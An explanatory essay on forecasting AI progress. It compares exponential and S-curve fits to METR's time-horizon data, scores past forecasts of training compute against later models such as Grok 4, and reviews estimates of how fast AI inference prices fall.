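A shortfall of about 10% from the exponential trend would not be visible in METR's time-horizon data. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days that METR measured, a model released one month late would fall short by the same amount, and measurement error is much larger. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of 2.2 either way.

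The table shows three curves that start with the same 196-day doubling time and all reach 5 hours today.

| Years from today | Exponential (hours) | Ceiling of 500 hours | Ceiling of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 66 | 59 | 30 |
| 3 | 240 | 163 | 42 |
| 4 | 870 | 320 | 48 |

The curves differ by at most about 10% over the past two years, and a slightly different growth rate would hide most of that difference. Four years from now, the highest curve is 18 times the lowest.

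Even a forecaster who knew the ceiling would have little reason to damp the trend early. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so a series at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate. Most of the slowdown comes between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, which would take about 3.4 years at METR's doubling time. An ordinary damped trend cuts growth from the first year, so it fits a series with a distant ceiling poorly.

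### Simulated curves and real epidemics

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be less than 20% off, with 90% confidence. The data don't cover half the curve until the inflection point, and METR's estimates for recent models are far less precise than 10%. The rule also assumes that the series is logistic.

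Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warned that every fitting program tends to set the ceiling too low, and that noisy data make this worse. He had fitted logistic curves to thousands of real series and remained an advocate of the method. His remedy for the low ceilings was to repeat the fit with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributed this to bad luck, since the error was within the range he expected.

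*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general explanation. Early data show much about the initial growth rate and very little about the ceiling, while the reverse is true of data after the inflection point. Curves fitted too early tend to put the ceiling at about twice the latest value, which places the inflection point near the present. In a simulated epidemic, each later forecast gave a later inflection date, until the actual inflection occurred.

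Some published forecasts have predicted a peak too early or a final total too low. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. A COVID-19 forecast published in July 2020 predicted 14 million infections in total, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Later waves of infection, which no single S-curve could represent, explain part of that error.

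Sandberg and colleagues also tried to recover a ceiling of 1 from five noisy data points before the inflection. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages overstate the method's accuracy because it started from the assumption that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, which already gives an average of 1. Any single estimate was also much less certain than the average.

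Growth also may not slow in the way the logistic formula assumes. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that stays exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Even unlimited, noise-free data from before the halfway point would contain no information about the ceiling. A logistic fit would still produce an estimate, but its apparent precision would come from the assumed formula. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows unusually early.

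A visible slowdown in an epidemic can be weak evidence that cases will peak. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled COVID-19 in Spain, allowing people to enter and leave confinement. The model was fitted to data up to 29 March 2020, when active cases were still rising, but more slowly. It gave only a 26% chance that confinement would make cases peak, and a 74% chance that they would keep growing exponentially at a lower rate.

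Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues generated complete, noise-free data from an epidemic that confinement would not control, the fitted model still gave a 3% chance that confinement would control it, and the possible paths varied widely. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast.

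Their result also suggests that a bend in an AI trend may be an ordinary breakpoint, after which growth continues at a slower exponential rate. At first, this looks the same as growth slowing towards a ceiling.

### A logistic fit to time horizons

METR declined to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and it warned that small differences in the data could lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

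Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, argued that the slowdown had already begun. In February 2026 they fitted a logistic curve to 15 of METR's frontier models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

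The comparison favours the logistic curve because it was the only one fitted to minimise squared error in minutes. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which treat a 20% miss the same way for every model. Squared errors in minutes give a 20% miss more weight when the model's time horizon is longer, as the next table shows. The table uses METR's figures, including early ones that the course page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces.

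| Model | Time horizon | Squared error from a 20% miss (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.4 seconds | 0.00006 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.7 minutes | 14 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 750 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 minutes | 1,050 |

An error in fitting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts 75 times as much as an equal percentage error on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 16 million times as much as one on GPT-2. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve. Castro and colleagues fitted their epidemic model on a log scale to avoid giving later points too much weight.

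The exponential's mean squared error of 340 is also less damaging than it seems. Over 15 models the squared errors add up to 5,100, and a single miss of 71 minutes would account for nearly all of that. A curve that passed 71 minutes above the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have reached that estimate only three and a half months before the model did, and would still be well inside METR's 95% interval. METR described the model's result as on-trend.

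The inflection date and METR's figures are enough to recover the approximate ceiling. A logistic curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 fits best when its ceiling is about three and a half hours, which gives a mean squared error close to the reported 27. This curve puts GPT-4's time horizon at less than half a minute, more than ten times too low, and GPT-2's thousands of times too low. These errors barely affect the mean squared error because they are only a few minutes or seconds.

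METR had already published a time horizon above the ceiling before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared. In December 2025 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. On 20 February 2026 METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6 that was high enough to do so. After a later correction, the estimate was 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Later models scored higher still.

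Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this fit first among slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early. The list also includes United Nations population forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Alexander chose these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. A forecaster who had expected processor clock speeds to level off in 2004 would have been right.

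### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model, and the later measurements are weaker evidence against it. It separates base ability from reasoning ability, which improved rapidly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The model fits an S-curve to each and multiplies the two to get overall ability. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

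Their theorem covers the product of any fixed number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Each curve adds to the product's growth rate, but its contribution disappears as it levels off. For example, if three curves each start by doubling every year, their product grows eightfold a year at first, then about fourfold, then twofold, and finally stops growing. On a logarithmic chart, the product bends downwards in steps.

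The theorem shows that growth must fade if the list of components is fixed. Forecasters must still estimate how many components there are and when each will level off, using the same kind of early data that cannot reliably determine a single ceiling.

Epoch AI's backtest also separated reasoning models from others, but it pointed to an acceleration, with scores on three measures rising two to three times as fast for reasoning models. A backtest is stronger evidence than Ge and colleagues' comparison on the data they had fitted. But none of Epoch AI's candidate curves had a ceiling, so the backtest could not show whether a curve with a ceiling would predict better. Both groups attribute recent growth to reasoning models. They disagree about whether that growth follows a new straight line or the lower part of another S-curve, and the data series are too short to settle the question.

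Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. Their model had more parameters than METR's, and they had too little data to hold some back for testing. They conceded that comparing the mean squared errors was unfair because the curves had been fitted in different ways. They had not verified that the two abilities multiply, and they left out other sources of progress, such as better training data. Their predicted plateau also depends on there being no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not offer the plateau as a rigorous forecast.

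It is still hard to tell whether the two-part model was right. Its predictions differ from METR's trend only from July 2026, and by then the leading models had time horizons near or above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

### When S-curves follow one another

Ge and colleagues are right that no quantity can grow exponentially forever. But a series can keep growing after individual S-curves level off if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a new technique takes over every two years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Every technique levels off, yet the total grows about tenfold every two years and looks roughly exponential. The same process may explain the long trends in computing.

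Modis describes such successions and notes that a large S-curve can consist of smaller ones. If the next technique arrives late, growth slows for a while and then recovers. A logistic curve fitted during the slowdown will put the ceiling only a little above the current level. The uneven difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian found could have a similar effect, because steady progress would seem to slow once models had passed the easier part of the scale.

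Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, each of which improved until it approached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because there was too little economic or political will to develop anything faster. A logistic curve fitted to an early generation would have levelled off too soon, and a straight line fitted to all of them would have kept rising after the record stopped. Nobody could have told from the speeds alone whether another generation would follow.

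For a trend whose causes are unknown, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, under which a process is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Counted from 2019, rapid AI progress has lasted seven years, so it would have an even chance of continuing for another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two. As with Laplace's rule, these estimates depend on the start date the forecaster chooses.

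The forecast also depends on whether the rule applies to time or to the level reached. At METR's doubling time, seven more years would mean about thirteen more doublings, multiplying time horizons by about 8,000. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that someone who knows only the current level, and considers every scale equally plausible, would guess a ceiling of about twice that level, or one more doubling. The same kind of ignorance can therefore support either forecast. Sandberg and colleagues also note that a series is unlikely to be near the midpoint of its S-curve at any given moment, because it spends most of its time close to zero or close to the ceiling.

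A ceiling is much more useful if it comes from outside the series. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. Time horizons and training compute have no obvious maximum, so forecasters would have to estimate one from limits on resources such as electricity, chips or money. A rough estimate would be enough at first. If the time horizon is 5 hours today, lowering the ceiling from 500 hours to 250 would reduce the two-year forecast only from 59 hours to 53.

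## Training compute: forecasts against the record

Training compute has no obvious ceiling, and most forecasters have simply extended its past growth. They have published such forecasts since 2018, long enough to score the results. Estimates of a model's training compute are usually accurate to within a factor of two or three, so small misses mean little, but several forecasts missed by far more than that.

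### The 2018 trend line

The debate began with OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the training compute of prominent AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Compute had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The trend rested on just 15 systems, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

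OpenAI gave several reasons why the growth might last. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once, and the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but added that past trends can't show how long growth will continue. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) reports that OpenAI's technology chief, Greg Brockman, went further and told a US House committee that the company expected the growth to continue for another five years. Nearly five years later, in March 2023, the extrapolated trend had reached 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 4,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

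OpenAI never published a figure for 2025, but its trend line is easy to extend. The largest training run Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The table starts from AlphaGo Zero, at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and applies several rules that a forecaster could have used in 2018 or 2019.

| Rule | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Error (orders of magnitude) |
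|---|---|---|
| Straight line, doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10³¹ | 4.7 too high |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 a year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 too high |
| Average of the slopes before and after 2012 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 too high |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 a year | 5 × 10²⁶ | about right |
| Slope before 2012, doubling every two years | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 too low |

Fitting only the data since the latest break in the trend would not have helped. OpenAI's 2019 addendum put that break in about 2012, so this method gives the straight line in the first row. Averaging the fast trend with the older, slower one did much better. This supports the cautious advice from Armstrong, Green and Graefe that Gardner had criticised, though it is only one case.

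Damping with φ = 0.8 did better still, while damping with φ = 0.9 did worse than averaging. But growth almost stopped and then recovered, whereas a damped trend assumes that it fades gradually. When GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the forecast with φ = 0.8 was already about 40 times too high. By 2025, forecast growth had slowed to about 1.5-fold a year, while actual compute was growing four- or fivefold. The early overestimate of compute and the later underestimate of its growth happened to cancel in July 2025.

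Error bands would have shown some of the uncertainty in extrapolating this trend. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend from AlexNet to the end of 2017 using 31 systems, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Extrapolated over nearly eight years, the two ends of that interval give forecasts more than five orders of magnitude apart. Even the slowest growth rate in the interval gives a forecast of about ten times Grok 4's training compute. The interval covers uncertainty about the past growth rate, but not the chance that the rate would change.

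### Why critics expected it to end

Carey estimated how long growth in the compute used for the largest AI experiments could remain affordable. That compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation had been falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. If both trends continued, the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, and a thousandfold improvement in hardware would add three or four more years.

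Carey called these figures upper bounds, and they proved very loose. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, a fortieth of the budget Carey had allowed for a private company. The trend ended while companies could still have afforded to continue it, so a straight-line forecast to the limit of affordability would also have been far too high.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that the same data need not be a reason to expect very capable systems sooner, and could easily be a reason to expect them later.

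By 2021 there was evidence that growth in training compute had stalled at about the time OpenAI published its trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. They also cite Lohn and Musser, who in 2022 extended the 3.4-month doubling to future training costs, judged it unsustainable, and suspected that a slowdown had already begun.

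These critics were right about the old trend, but extrapolating the slower growth that followed would have worked no better. Lyzhov put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at more than two years. Extending that rate from GPT-3 gives at most 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2025, nearly 300 times too little. Lyzhov argued only that the fast trend was over and did not offer the slow rate as a forecast.

### One trend or two

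Sevilla and colleagues identified their eras in 2022 from a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. They chose systems that were highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best of their time, and dropped a few with unusually low compute. The break around 2010 is clear, and moving it to 2012 barely changes the growth rates on either side.

The compute trend for the largest models was harder to interpret. From late 2015, a few company projects used roughly 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to 16 of them, with a doubling time of 9.9 months, compared with 5.7 months for the rest. They compared growth before and after December 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, appeared. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals.

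| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

Training compute can be read as following a single trend that slowed a little after 2017, or as following two trends, with ordinary models continuing as before and large projects forming a separate group whose growth slowed sharply. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second reading because a single trend did not seem to continue past 2017 and because companies had begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects. But they were not confident in the distinction. The slow growth among large projects might have been noise, or the result of a temporary chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets or unpublished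 models.

Other ways of separating large models from regular ones gave similar doubling times, between 10.3 and 11.6 months. Including the two AlphaGo systems made more difference. With them, compute for record-setting models after 2015 doubled about once a year, but without them it doubled about as fast as in 2010–2015. These game-playing programs used most of their compute to simulate games, and because they came early in the period, they made later growth look slow.

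The faster rate better predicted the compute of later models. The large-scale trend ended at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Extrapolating from there with a 9.9-month doubling time gives a forecast ten times too low for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 35 times too low for Grok 4 in July 2025. With the 5.7-month doubling time of ordinary models, the Grok 4 forecast is only four times too low. Following the most recent apparent break would therefore have made the forecast much worse.

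In 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the co-authors, also used these fits with Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla to project compute over several decades. They assumed that growth would eventually slow from its rate since 2010 to its earlier rate, but not before about 2030. Their projection for 2025 therefore extends the faster trend, and it has been reasonably accurate so far.

### Four- to fivefold a year

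In its 2024 update, Epoch AI stopped treating large models as a separate group and looked at the ten largest models at any time. The choice of ten made little difference, since cutoffs from the top five to the top twenty gave growth of 5.2- to 5.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. The AlphaGo systems still affected the estimate of growth after the 2018 break, which was 4.2-fold a year without them and 3.3-fold with them.

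Epoch AI's suggested explanation for the break is that most experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. This fits OpenAI's own history of the boom, in which most projects in 2012–2014 used one to eight graphics chips and large ones in 2014–2016 used 10 to 100. A jump of that kind can happen only once, and a forecaster could have noticed this in 2018 without a statistical test.

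Language models went through a similar phase later. Their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth among the largest models slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, once they had caught up with the biggest systems in other fields.

Epoch AI recommended growth of four- to fivefold a year as a baseline for forecasts, so later models test that baseline on data that wasn't available when Epoch set it. The largest model Epoch knew of in May 2024 was Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the recommended rates, that would grow to between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, 19 months after Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast did very well, but the test was easy, because growth of 3.3-fold a year would have given 3.3 × 10²⁶, which is also within the usual measurement error.

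The trend since then is less clear. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. But xAI's Grok 3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Grok 4 barely raised that record. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, by which time growth of four- to fivefold a year would have taken the record to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

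Developers rarely publish their training compute, so larger runs may exist that outsiders cannot measure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks on its public forecasting site whether any model will be trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). On the fivefold trend, a model should have reached that level around the end of 2025.

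### When the best model is not the largest

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI had warned against extending this series a year earlier. Training compute for five flagship GPT models grew an estimated 10.9-fold a year, but the 90% interval ran from 4.0- to 62.6-fold, and a slowing trend fitted the data better. Extending the 10.9-fold rate from GPT-4 gives 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025. That is about 100 times Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5, which was a larger training run than GPT-5. As in 2018, the fast rate came from a few models over a few years.

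Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to useful tasks. They increasingly do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that succeed. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made post-training so productive that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

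In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data, and it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

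By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and sustaining that pace would then require total training compute to grow almost as fast. Epoch AI therefore expected the pace to last little more than a year, after which total training compute would return to its older trend. It forecast that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under that name, but the forecast is hard to score without published compute figures.

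Forecasters now have to distinguish the largest training run from the training run of the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest known run reached about 24 times GPT-4's compute. The definition of training compute is also uncertain, because it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

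The companies' total use of compute kept growing. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those costs cover inference as well as research and training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

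A company's compute use may be a better series to forecast than its largest training run, because it doesn't jump when developers change their methods. The record is short, however. Epoch AI began publishing estimates for five leading developers only in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

### Forecasts of spending

Two well-known forecasts concerned the cost of the largest training run. In her 2020 report "Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train AI that matches human abilities. She projected that the cost of the largest run would rise from about $20 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2-fold a year. It would then double every two years until 2040, and eventually grow no faster than the economy. Her forecast was damped, with most of the slowdown after 2025.

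Cotra forecast the near-term growth rate of training costs well. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The forecast level of spending was somewhat too high. Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, or roughly $400 million in 2020 dollars, so Cotra's forecast was about 2.5 times the outcome. A more conservative version of the forecast, $300 million, was closer.

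The implied forecast of compute was even closer. Cotra's figures imply that a dollar bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. If that amount grew by 35% a year, as Epoch AI later estimated, $1 billion would buy about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, almost the same as Grok 4 used. The spending forecast was too high, but Grok 4 got more compute per dollar than this calculation assumes, which offset the error.

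Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also judges that Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, though the forecasts left out the growing length of training runs. Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. Cotra expected gains of about 30% a year, but later estimates put them at about 200%.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, two years after Cotra's report, experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, forecast how much the largest training run would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was below $50 million, roughly what GPT-4 cost to train in 2022. Even their typical 95th-percentile estimate, which they gave only a 5% chance of being too low, was about $70 million, with each further doubling taking more than six years.

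These forecasters did not yet know about ChatGPT or the cost of GPT-4, but there were signs that much larger runs were possible. Early that year, Sevilla and colleagues had noted that OpenAI had $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, though it might have spread them over many experiments.

The next table compares the forecasts with Grok 4's training compute. The first four rows each extend a published growth rate, whether or not anyone offered it as a forecast for 2025. The last three use forecasts or baselines published in advance.

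| Forecast | Rule | Years ahead | Forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2012–2018 trend | Straight line through a boom | 7.8 | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 55,000 times too high |
| Growth in 2018–2020 | Straight line through a lull | 5.1 | At most 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Nearly 300 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | Straight line since the 2015 break | 3.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 times too low |
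| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale growth rate | Straight line since the 2010 break | 3.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Straight line, four- to fivefold a year | 1.6 | 4.5–6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About right |
| Cotra, 2020 | Fast growth that fades after 2025 | 5 | $1 billion | 2.5 times too high |
| Tournament, 95th percentile, 2022 | Growth almost stops | About 2.5 | $70 million | 6 times too low |

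The forecasts cover very different periods, so their errors are not directly comparable. The tournament's upper estimate looked only half as far ahead as Cotra's forecast but was further off. Its target date was the end of 2024, about half a year before Grok 4. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably cost at least $200 million, so the estimate was already too low by then.

### Which years to fit

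Straight-line extrapolation produced both the worst forecast of training compute and some of the best, depending mostly on which years forecasters used to measure the slope. Five years of boom gave a growth rate more than twice as high as the one that followed, and three years of lull gave one far too low. The most successful slopes averaged over both the boom and the lull, and over the apparent breaks of 2015 and 2018, but excluded data from before 2010. Extending the pre-2010 rate from 2022 would have given a forecast about 160 times too low for July 2025.

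This matches Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, in which discarding old data after a large break and averaging over small breaks made forecasts more accurate. But in 2018 nobody had a decade of data from after the large break. The best protection available was to damp the trend or average it with the older one, but the errors would still have been large.

A forecaster now has to choose whether to extrapolate the average growth since 2020 or the known record since early 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2027 will use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 60 times as much as if the record stays where it is. By September 2026, 19 months had passed since Grok 3. An earlier lull, after AlphaGo Zero, lasted 31 months until GPT-3 set a slightly higher record, which GPT-4 then raised about 70-fold in less than three years.

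## Inference prices: forecasts against the record

Forecasters have published predictions about training compute but hardly any about inference prices, so most of the evidence on price forecasts has to come from backtests. Inference price series are short and noisy. Of the AI series, they most resemble those on which damped-trend forecasts won in the competitions.

### Three prices that move differently

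"The price of AI" can mean what a company charges per token for its best model, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, or the cost of running the best model on a whole task. The table uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, as the benchmark. Token prices in the table are averages that weight input and output prices three to one, the usual convention.

| Series | Example | Change |
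|---|---|---|
| Price per token, OpenAI flagship | $7.50 per million for GPT-4o (May 2024), $11.25 for GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Up 1.5-fold in two years |
| Cost of a fixed score | 75% on GPQA Diamond: $0.30 a question with o3 (January 2025), $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna (mid-2026) | Down about 725-fold in 18 months |
| Cost per task, record-setting models | Best model on science, mathematics and software benchmarks | Up 3- to 18-fold a year |

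Flagship token prices can stay flat because companies tend to sell each new model at about the price of the one it replaces. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the GPQA example, and *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the final price. Part of that fall seems to have come from a single 80% price cut that OpenAI made on 30 July. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, so that figure probably reflects the reduced price. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

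The third series rises because record scores take more reasoning. *The Price of Progress* gives a hypothetical case in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

Later models often need fewer tokens to match an earlier model's score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

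### How fast fixed-score prices have fallen

Epoch AI's 2025 study estimated that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year across 21 combinations of benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold. For each combination, it listed every model that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model and, if there were at least four such models, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. When it excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold.

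The study left out reasoning models because their answers are so long. Epoch AI checked the total cost of running some benchmarks and found that it had usually fallen about as fast as the price per token. In the case with the largest gap, out of six, the total cost fell 200-fold a year while the price per token fell 400-fold. Developers may also have tuned small models to well-known tests, in which case the same score would indicate less capability over time. For these reasons, by February 2026 Epoch AI itself was treating the study as weak evidence and estimated a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

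*The Price of Progress* had found a similar rate. It covered April 2024 to November 2025, included almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens used by their price at the time. It also tried to separate the causes. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The study therefore attributed the difference between the trends for all models and for open models to shrinking profit margins. It then divided the open-model trend by the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and treated the remainder as algorithmic progress.

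| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The split is rough, with a 90% interval of 5 to 26 for the AIME total and 2 to 11 for open models alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with only 13 usable prices, the interval includes a price rise.

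### The newest data

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That is about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell.

Prices fall far more slowly in measures that cover the whole market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) weights prices by how many tokens customers buy and adjusts for capability, speed and other features. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the adjusted price fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. The average price customers paid fell only 17% a year, even though some buyers moved to cheaper models.

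In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Prices adjusted for capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year. The 40% estimate depends on the benchmarks, and excluding six that may have leaked into training data usually gave a slower decline. Zhu could not establish whether the cost per completed task, adjusted for capability, had risen or fallen.

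These results don't directly contradict Roodman's. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves much more than the average across all models on sale. Zhu's data on cost per task include only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's cost records, too few to test the 13-fold rate.

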